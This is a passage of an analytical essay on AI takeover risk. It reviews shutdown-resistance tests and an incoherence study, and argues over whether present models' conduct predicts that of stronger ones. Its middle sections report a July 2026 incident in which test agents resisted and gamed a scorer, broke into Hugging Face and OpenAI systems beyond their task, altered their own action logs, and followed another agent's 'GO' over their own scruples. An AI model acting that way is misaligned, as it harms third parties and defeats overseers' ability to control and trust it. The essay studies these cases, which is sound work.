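Summerfield and colleagues think such tests seem alarming because of their cover story. The model has two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be switched off, and it vacillates between them. They suggest an equivalent test, telling a model to recommend one dessert while also informing it that another is better. The model might well vacillate then too, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

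Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this explanation by rewriting Palisade's instructions. When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. A later, larger Palisade study by Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models. Some still interfered with the shutdown script after explicit instructions not to, in up to 97 per cent of runs under some conditions.

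*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations. But it argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether the tests can support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when the consequence would be an existential catastrophe.

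The DeepMind result makes it unlikely that the models it covered had any attachment to staying on, since one clear sentence removed the behaviour. It weakens the argument from instrumental convergence less, because that argument never relied on such an attachment. A model that disables a script because it has maths problems left is behaving much like Omohundro's robot. Unlike the robot, though, the models stopped when told which instruction came first, so their instructions still controlled how far they would go to finish. How reassuring this is in practice depends on how often users will think to rank their instructions, and most people who give an agent a job do not tell it to let them interrupt it.

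### Whether failures are consistent or random

These tests count how often a model does something bad. They do not measure whether its bad behaviour keeps serving the same end, and a takeover would require a great many actions that did. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, devised a way to measure this. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

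error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that answers 3 every time has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is 0, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as its total variance divided by its total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

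A machine that steadily pursued the wrong goal would fail mostly through bias. A machine with high incoherence, or a "hot mess," might cause something like an industrial accident but would be less likely to carry out a plan.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of public models on science and general-knowledge questions, real programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The models' errors were more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked the same question about disconnection.

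When the runs on each question were split at the median amount of reasoning, the longer runs were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate. The difficulty of the questions alone therefore doesn't explain the link between long reasoning and incoherence. Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it gave the model more room to correct mistakes.

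The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. Hägele and colleagues suggest that models learn which way to go before they learn to keep going that way over many steps.

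### What the incoherence measure leaves out

Because incoherence is a share of the error, it can rise while a model becomes more reliable in every respect. Suppose that each tenfold increase in size divides bias² by four and variance by two. These invented numbers follow the pattern of the optimiser experiment:

| Relative size | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
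| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 80% |

The largest model is the most incoherent, meaning that random variation makes up the largest share of its error, but its answers vary only a quarter as much as the smallest model's. For a long plan, the amount of variation matters more than its share of the error, because a model that rarely makes mistakes is no less of a threat when those few mistakes are random.

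Another limitation is that most of the tasks had correct answers, which Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training rewarded. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that this gap would become the main source of error as models improve, because greater ability reduces other errors but brings a model closer to the flawed target. They conclude that their results make research on reward hacking more important relative to other kinds of misalignment. The study is therefore evidence against a scenario in which a machine invents a strange goal and pursues it flawlessly, but much weaker evidence against one in which it competently pursues a badly chosen score.

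Random errors can also cancel out. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. They doubt that averaging would work for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. But a large group of agents can try many things in parallel and copy whatever works, so the coherence of a single agent may not predict what a group could do.

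### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. It gave the agents no internet access and meant to keep them isolated from each other.

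According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had already found ways around both restrictions. In May, one left a note asking whether any other agent had found a missing file. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. But the people who led the response to a related security incident in early July did not realise what the activity meant, and testing resumed.

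METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness could not be exploited. One agent stuck on such a task set up a message board that other agents could find.

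Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of some of its servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for other systems. From 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July.

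The agents did not need any of this to pass. Soon after the message board appeared, they worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But some of them had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, but the agents kept working for days to get around one. OpenAI reports that this did not improve their scores.

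The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other attempts at the test, which might show how the scorer worked. METR thinks this was a stronger motive than finding answers, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had none. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and such tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board.

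### How the agents worked together

One agent joined the board about ten hours after it began and divided the work of defeating the scorer into several lines of research. In its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

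Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to take part. METR believes the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached alone. But agents also duplicated each other's work, got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

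Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, though the other agent had no right to authorise anything.

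Other agents refused. One called the attack clearly unethical and declined to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. When an agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, it was told not to do so without explicit consent, because that would mean manipulating a person. So at least some of the agents willing to break into a company's servers still objected to deceiving someone by email.

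At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records METR examined also showed clear interest in altering the log of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in some places. All the alterations METR found were small trials. In every case METR saw where an agent gave its reasons, it wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. The agents discussed the plan openly in their chains of thought and made no similar effort to disguise them.

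This evidence is stronger than most of what Summerfield and colleagues criticised, because nobody wrote a scenario to tempt the agents into a conspiracy and METR had about 1,300 full transcripts rather than a few striking extracts. But the agents' job was to hack, so they were already closer to an attack than an office assistant would be. METR's investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, could not run the main model themselves, and left much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. Their account of what the agents believed and wanted also relies largely on chains of thought, and Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether such text reflects the process that produces a model's behaviour. The agents' actions are at least consistent with what they wrote, since they kept working on the scorer long after they had the flags.

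### Christiano's reading

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the July hack was close to something much worse. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, speaking only for himself. In an introduction to a published version, the podcast host Rob Wiblin writes that, in Christiano's view, the hack "followed almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would". The main things missing were treating humans as obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over completely.

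Developers reward models for high scores in training. Christiano argues that this makes models pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly.

People then become part of the problem the agent is solving, since they can correct its score, change its task or switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *"That's Terrifying": Godfather Of AI Takes 18-Month Warning To EU Leaders* (2026) quotes Christiano warning that "future agents may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and would then look for ways to overcome it. The things the agents treated as obstacles in July were a restricted network, another company's servers and a scorer they had misunderstood.

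Turner argued earlier that a network trained with rewards need not end up with reward as its goal. That remains logically true, but the agents in this episode reasoned at length about the scorer and acted on their conclusions. OpenAI calls this metagaming. It reports that complex cheating became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training then reinforced it. The agents also sought access, credentials and information because these would be useful to the group whatever its members were working on. Bostrom's thesis predicts this kind of intermediate goal, and it appeared here in systems that began as language models.

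Wanting a high score does not by itself lead to a takeover, because the desire may end with the test. The score would become a motive for permanent control only if an agent also cared about later scores, or about the scores of many other agents, because people could always reset the test afterwards. Christiano does not claim that the July agents were like this. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he says that the July event and similar ones caused "very small-scale harms", and that much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might do irreversible damage.

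### The case for a narrower explanation

The same facts support a much less dramatic account, in which the agents single-mindedly pursued a score because OpenAI had set up the test badly. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and the agents had no good way to report that a task was broken and stop. OpenAI had not applied the safety instructions, automatic reviewers and monitors that it uses elsewhere. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

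OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while working on the same tasks. When OpenAI ran the test with the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to do this could fall by a factor of more than 100. Summerfield and colleagues had found this sort of comparison missing from earlier research. The result suggests that the behaviour depended heavily, though not necessarily entirely, on the situation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

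The entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan thinks incidents like this should be treated separately from the question of human extinction. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he conceded that he could not rule out extinction, but compared it to aliens landing tomorrow. The July episode gives his view some support, because nothing METR reports suggests that any agent had the goal of controlling people.

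Fixation on a score explains most of what the agents did, but it does not easily explain the experiments in which they risked their own results for the group. They did so partly because many of them believed they had nothing to lose. They thought the scorer would already reject them for having seen the flag, and recruiters used this as an argument. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as an extension of training in which agents legitimately share work, an explanation that also requires no secret purpose.

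The absence of a lasting goal is less reassuring. Each agent's goal may have ended with its run, but notes, tools and unfinished plans remained on the message board. The agent that started the board shared its research with a newcomer working on the same task, and the newcomer became the main coordinator, so the project outlasted some of the agents that worked on it. But activity on the board fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified, so the project still depended on agents that OpenAI could stop.

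The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described agents that escaped similar restrictions to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such cases and let independent researchers study the motives behind the worst ones. Its own inquiry at OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the July agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Christiano's reading and the narrower one differ most on these two points.

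## Whether evidence from present models carries over to stronger ones

The models that blackmailed an executive in a test and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have taken over the world. Their behaviour is evidence about AI takeover only if stronger systems will behave in roughly the same way. The same condition applies to the much more common observation that present models are helpful and polite. Many people who fear catastrophe doubt that this good behaviour will last, and their critics object that no observation could then prove them wrong.

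### Skills that generalise further than good conduct

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, predicted what he called a sharp left turn. He argued that at some point an AI would reason well enough to master fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expected that its good conduct would not carry over to these fields, because training would have given it only shallow habits suited to the situations it was trained in.

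Soares expected this difference because experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. An engineer who miscalculates how much weight a bridge can bear finds out when it fails, and the physics she learns applies to other bridges. An AI that has learned to please people instead of helping them gets no such correction, and it gets better at pleasing them as its reasoning improves.

His main comparison was with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people did not adopt that goal, and they used contraception once they were clever enough to invent it. Soares and Yudkowsky rely on evolution again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that one of their examples is the human craving for ice cream and Doritos.

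Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution is a bad comparison for AI training. Natural selection acts only on genes, which hold very little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns during life, whereas training directly adjusts every weight in a network. They consider human learning a closer parallel. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. Kraus adds that no engineer monitored evolution, paused it or ran clever tests on it.

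This weakens the analogy a good deal, though it does not show that training gives developers what they want. S.K., a reader who annotated the Mechanize essay, notes that cultures also condemn extramarital sex without stopping it. Soares's point about feedback is also unaffected, since it doesn't depend on evolution. The best evidence against him so far is that most of present models' good conduct has carried over, along with their skills, to new tools and to many situations that were not in their training data. He can answer that models have not yet gone far enough beyond their training for their conduct to fall behind their skills.

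### An AI that could not win

Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument, which applies even if an AI's character never changes. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they divide AI development into a period when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals, and a later period when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on the earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

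An agent with the kind of threshold Carlsmith describes would pass tests before reaching it and rebel afterward. S.K. applies this point to present models, none of which could take over or survive without people. A model that somehow destroyed humanity would gain nothing by it. That present models don't try is therefore little evidence of what they would do if they could win.

The argument is much weaker for small offences. A present model cannot take over the world, but it can often cheat on a task or take some computing power without being caught. If it would gain from doing so and would probably get away with it, its restraint is evidence about its motives. A patient schemer might give up small gains to avoid discovery, but a model whose goals end with each task has no reason to wait, so its faults should appear first in small offences. The July agents showed faults of this kind, and some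 also showed scruples.

Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between AI that people can easily switch off and AI that could wipe out humanity. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily switch it off but it also couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people observe and correct the problems. They compare this to engineering each generation of children to be a little cleverer. The enhanced people might end up far more powerful than everyone else, but society would have had many chances to notice problems along the way.

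They also note that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, found problems and patched them. But in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's more recent GPT-6.2 Astra brilliant at hard problems and poor at working out what the user wanted. He says it pursues whatever an AI grader would rate highly, and he calls it "pretty misaligned". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted at its release that the company had more to do to make its models nice to work with. Mowshowitz's review is one person's judgement, and "nice to work with" may be partly a matter of style. Still, the review suggests that a more capable model can be harder to direct than the one before.

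### Ruthenis's claim that current AI is the wrong thing to study

Thane Ruthenis discounts evidence from present models more thoroughly than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In his 2023 essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, he asks readers to set aside the word "AI". He argues that the old arguments are about agents that understand the world and act on it as people do, but with inhuman values and far more processing power, while the reassuring research is about whatever current training produces. Nobody would study the hand-coded computer opponents in video games from around 2000 to learn how a language model works, though people call both AI. He thinks researchers make the same mistake when they apply findings about language models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

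Ruthenis cites humans as evidence that dangerous minds are possible. People plot, deceive, win power over millions of others, talk themselves into strange ideologies, and become bitter enemies over tiny differences in values. He argues that a machine with stronger versions of the same abilities would be dangerous for the same reasons. Optimists reply that researchers find no such plotter inside language models, and conclude that powerful AI will be safe. Ruthenis accepts the observation but concludes instead that language models are not on the way to AGI. He expects that they would remain safe at 1,000 times their size, apart from misuse by people, as long as developers kept the same training setup.

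Ruthenis's essay depends on his claim that one limit holds down both danger and ability, which readers attacked in the comments. One wrote that AI no cleverer than people, but cheap and 100 times as fast, would already transform research. Such an AI might be unable to plan within a single pass through its network, the computation that produces one token, and so have to write out its plans where people could read them. This commenter put the chance of AI that could automate research but not plan in a single pass at about 15 per cent. Another thought the chance was much higher, because the designs that are quickest to train tend to do little in each pass. A third objected that developers were not on course to make written reasoning a reliable record of a model's thinking. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been accurate, but he mostly stood by the essay.

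Ruthenis also predicted that language models would never invent whole new fields or make stellar discoveries on their own. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had resisted mathematicians since 1859. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved it. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Strictly speaking, the prediction still holds, since Claude had a human collaborator and a proof is not a new field. But this is very close to the sort of discovery that Ruthenis thought language models could not make.

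If the report is accurate, there are two possible explanations. Great ability may not require hidden plotting, in which case Ruthenis was wrong to link them. Or the heavy reinforcement learning that developers added after he wrote may have turned the systems into something other than what he called safe. He had warned that developers might make such a change without noticing that it removed their grounds for calling the system safe. Either way, his essay no longer gives a reason to think that today's language models will be safe however large they get.

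### Whether any observation could count against the theory

Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's approach is unscientific. They ask that a theory about current training methods make testable predictions about current models, though they don't demand that the pair produce a hostile superintelligence. As they read it, the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and people rarely or never do. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that models this capable would be easy to make friendly, but have since claimed that their theory fitted these developments all along.

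Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendly words are poor evidence, because its makers trained it to talk that way and many different motives could produce the same words. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. She might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody has reason to think so without specific evidence.

They are right that the number of possible bad motives is not evidence of a bad motive. But people trust the coworker because they know a great deal about how people who share food later behave. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that have become able to overrule humans. Even among humans, how friendly people were before they gained great power has sometimes been a poor guide to what they did afterwards.

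Yudkowsky and Soares also cite evidence of their own, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail, models that chose to let a person die in a staged scenario, cheating on programming tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT's period of extreme flattery, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. They say these cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all these behaviours are human and rare. This does little to reassure S.K., since human drives did not stop Germans from endorsing Nazism and committing genocide. S.K. also mentions GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is hard to explain as a human drive.

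Both sides apply their standards of evidence unevenly. Anyone who cites blackmail and cheating as support for the theory of alien drives should also count long stretches without them as at least slight evidence against it. The attack on Hugging Face is likewise direct evidence of bad motives if millions of harmless conversations are direct evidence of good ones.

### Whether gradual progress gives more than one chance

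Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, thought its whole argument depended on an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement accelerates until one AI surpasses all of humanity. She complained that the book introduces this idea in two sentences and never defends it. If progress is continuous, she argued, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. In her view, the claim that they have only one assumes that present AI is too unlike later AI for any current work to matter. Kraus finds the same gap. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be imagining a threshold like the one between chimpanzee and human intelligence, and notes that such a jump is far from certain.

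Max Harms, who works on alignment, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Space agencies already have spacecraft and plenty of relevant knowledge, but they get only one attempt because failure would be global, deadly and irreversible. That would be true even if the asteroid were like others that people had studied. Harms therefore thinks present work on alignment is relevant but insufficient. He also points out that the AI in the book's story cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control.

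His answer preserves the claim about one shot, but it leaves less reason to ignore present models. If the danger doesn't depend on a break between them and later systems, their behaviour is evidence about how later systems will behave, and good behaviour is at least somewhat reassuring. Harms largely accepts this, but he finds it hard to judge whether the first dangerous superintelligence will be much like current models. It might be the first to put real effort into scheming, because scheming wouldn't have helped a weaker one.

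Collier and her critics also use "continuous" differently. Collier means that AI's abilities grow in small steps. But evidence from present models carries over only if AI's behavior doesn't change abruptly, and behavior can change abruptly even when abilities grow smoothly, as in Carlsmith's threshold. Conversely, a sudden jump in ability might leave a model's behavior unchanged if its good character were ingrained enough.

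### A worked example

How much the good behaviour of present models tells us about later ones depends on continuity of conduct, meaning that whatever makes present models behave as they do will also govern later ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks future AI is 50 per cent likely to be misaligned, and then sees present models behave well. If future AI will be aligned, the chance of seeing this is 0.9. If it will be misaligned, the chance is 0.3 with continuity, because the fault would probably show already, and 0.9 without it, because present models would be behaving well for reasons that won't last. The estimated chance of misalignment should therefore fall to 25 per cent if conduct is continuous and stay at 50 per cent if it is not.

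Let *c* be the probability that conduct is continuous. The chance of good conduct now, if future AI will be misaligned, is then 0.3*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*), or 0.9 − 0.6*c*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(misaligned, given good conduct) = (0.9 − 0.6*c*) / (1.8 − 0.6*c*)

The same calculation works for bad conduct. The chance of bad conduct is 0.1 wherever the chance of good conduct was 0.9, and 0.7 where it was 0.3.

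| Probability that conduct is continuous | Probability of misalignment after good conduct | After bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

The value of present evidence, whether reassuring or alarming, depends on how far conduct carries over from present models to stronger ones. Someone who is certain that nothing carries over must ignore the blackmail tests as well as the polite conversations. If there is an even chance that conduct carries over, bad conduct raises the probability by 30 points and good conduct lowers it by only 10, because good conduct was likely in most cases anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore, without contradiction, give a few alarming incidents more weight than a great deal of ordinary politeness, but they must give the politeness some weight.

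Further observations of good conduct can reduce the probability of misalignment only so far. With even odds on continuity, even an unlimited number of independent good observations would bring it down only to one in three, because all of them would be consistent with a future break in conduct. If continuity were 90 per cent likely, the probability could fall to about 9 per cent, but no lower. Millions of harmless conversations cannot settle the dispute by themselves, and evidence about continuity would be more useful than another million conversations.

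Good conduct by present models also changes the estimate of continuity. Suppose someone starts out 95 per cent sure that future AI will be misaligned and gives even odds on continuity. After seeing good conduct, they are still 93 per cent sure of misalignment but think continuity only 27 per cent likely. Ruthenis reasons in much the same way. He was confident that a powerful AI would plot, saw that language models didn't, and decided that they were a different kind of thing. The inference is sound if his initial confidence was justified. Someone who began with even odds on both misalignment and continuity would end up at 40 per cent on each after seeing the same conduct. The two people would then disagree about continuity, even though they started with the same odds on it and saw the same evidence.

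### What would change their minds

The people in this dispute say more about why their opponents' evidence fails than about what evidence would change their own minds. Barnett and colleagues ask for specific signs that models are hiding malicious motives. They consider flattery and reward hacking the most plausible sources of future risk, because both have precedents, but they don't say how bad either would have to become before they feared a takeover. One of Ruthenis's commenters is more specific. He thinks people should worry less about scheming if AI agents become very capable while each pass through the network stays weak.

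Yudkowsky and Soares's story may offer a rough test. In it, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training and goes on to take over the world. A real AI has now reportedly done that mathematics with a mathematician's help, and no takeover has followed. This is weak evidence, because the story is not a forecast and Sable has many other abilities. But it is the kind of observation about an earlier system that Barnett and colleagues wanted the theory to make predictions about.

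A better test would be to use the behavior of one generation of models to predict how the next will behave with greater ability and more freedom. Continuity in behavior between generations would become more likely if predictions recorded in advance held up through several large improvements, and less likely if new models kept misbehaving in ways that tests of the old ones had missed. These predictions could not cover the final step to a system that could win against humans, but a good record would make a sudden change at that step less plausible.

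### Kokotajlo and Erdil on whether AI will stay nice

In November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about this. Erdil co-wrote the Mechanize essay and now works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that they agreed on far more than he had expected. But he lists an important crux, which is how well future AIs will treat people when they vastly outnumber and outthink us, and how relevant it is that current AIs mostly "seem to be pretty nice".

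Kokotajlo thinks that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AIs will be running things within a couple of years. *AI 2027* describes one way models could stop being nice. In S.K.'s summary, training gradually shifts from making the model helpful to making it succeed, and in one branch of the story the AI only pretends to be aligned until it is ready for a confrontation. In either case, the niceness of present models would offer little reassurance about stronger ones. In the essay he co-wrote, Erdil expected people to keep finding and fixing faults while AI systems could still only partly resist correction.

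Their disagreement about speed also affects how strongly the friendliness of today's models counts as evidence about later ones. Kokotajlo expects that once AI systems do all the research on AI, many of the limitations of today's models will disappear fairly quickly. The systems that mattered would then be many redesigns away from any that people had observed for long. Erdil thinks such a rapid feedback loop is much less likely in the next few years, which would leave more time to watch each stage. However, slower progress would not reassure someone who expects later AI to be trained by a different method. The introduction to Shapira's interview with Byrnes, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, warns that the next generation of AI won't be as friendly as today's Claude seems to be. If Byrnes is right that the next generation won't learn by imitation, Claude's behavior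 would not show how those systems would behave, even if they arrived gradually.

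## Whether current methods can produce the dangerous class

Researchers also disagree about whether the dangerous class will develop from today's language models. Some sceptics think language models will never become capable enough to take over and that nobody knows what kind of system would, so they consider the danger remote. Byrnes shares their doubts about language models but expects another method to produce superintelligence with very little warning. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him, because they see a continuous path from today's models to superintelligence.

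### The case that language models fall short

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how its actions would change a situation. Someone carrying a full cup upstairs uses one when she slows down before the turn. LeCun doubts that text contains enough information to build a good world model. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest language models get from text.

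In 2022 he proposed a different design. The system would learn largely from video, predicting the general course of events rather than every pixel. It would predict the results of several possible sequences of actions and carry out the one whose predicted result best met its designers' objectives.

A language model produces one token after another, and LeCun argued that its mistakes must accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of being a mistake that ruins the answer unless corrected, and the mistakes are independent, an answer of *n* tokens avoids them all with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With one mistake per 1,000 tokens, that is 37 per cent for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 per cent for one of 10,000. But a model can correct many mistakes after noticing them while reasoning or seeing a test fail. If it corrects 99 in every 100, the 10,000-token answer succeeds about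 90 per cent of the time.

Experience with programming counts against LeCun's argument. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that by late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace messaging app. The argument is stronger for work in which the model gets no feedback when it makes a mistake.

Even if LeCun is right about language models, the danger may not be remote. The system he wants to build would choose actions based on their predicted consequences, which is one of the conditions for instrumental convergence. It would resemble Bostrom's imagined optimiser more closely than a chatbot does, so its safety would depend heavily on the objectives its designers gave it.

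The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) is more dismissive. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he responded in September to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. He argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that "many, many key technical innovations" would have to come first. He adds that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those used to play games, study proteins and drive cars, have very little to do with language models. He expects the harm from the AI companies to be more hacking like the attack on Hugging Face, which he blames on reckless experiments.

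One of Newport's readers replied that early in 2026 the best models could not score above 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, and that by September they had completely solved it. Another reader answered that such tests measure knowledge, not raw intelligence.

Newport does not list the missing innovations. He dismisses the idea that language models will help find them as a "trope" that Silicon Valley futurists have repeated since the 1960s. The idea's age is not evidence against it, and the companies' own research records are a better guide to whether language models will help.

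### Byrnes's new method

In a 2025 essay, the first of a pair, Byrnes argued that the human cortex is evidence that a better method exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm can do all this, and that researchers haven't found it yet.

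In that essay he assumes, without arguing for it, that language models will stop short of superintelligence, and he admits that he could be wrong. As an example of something they will never do, he gives founding a company and building it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help.

He expects the new method to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run an AI with human ability at human speed, using a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of people or groups could then build one, and a government that monitored every giant data centre would miss most of them.

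He also expects little warning. Once the method is doing anything that looks relevant to human-level AI, he thinks only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate it from superintelligence. *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He thinks the method would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most about two years, and he does not rule out that happening in one training run. These estimates do not depend on AI improving itself.

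His reason is that the new method would not copy people. Language models became useful quickly because imitation gave them human knowledge, but he thinks this knowledge also limits them. A system that learns without imitation has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself board games. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it far beyond that takes little extra work.

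### Replies to Byrnes

The main objection is that an incomplete version of the method would come first, do a few valuable things, and attract heavy investment. Progress might then be fast, but people would have warning. Byrnes answers that this requires some obstacle that lets the method do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of effort, and he can't think of one. He adds that early versions will struggle to attract attention until they do something language models can't.

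If he is right about attention, better language models would shorten the warning time, because a new method would have to be more capable before anyone outside its field noticed it. But this explains only why early versions might go unnoticed, not why few steps would remain. To support the second claim, he relies on AlphaZero, which could play millions of games against itself under fixed rules. A system learning to run a company has no comparably fast and accurate way to practice.

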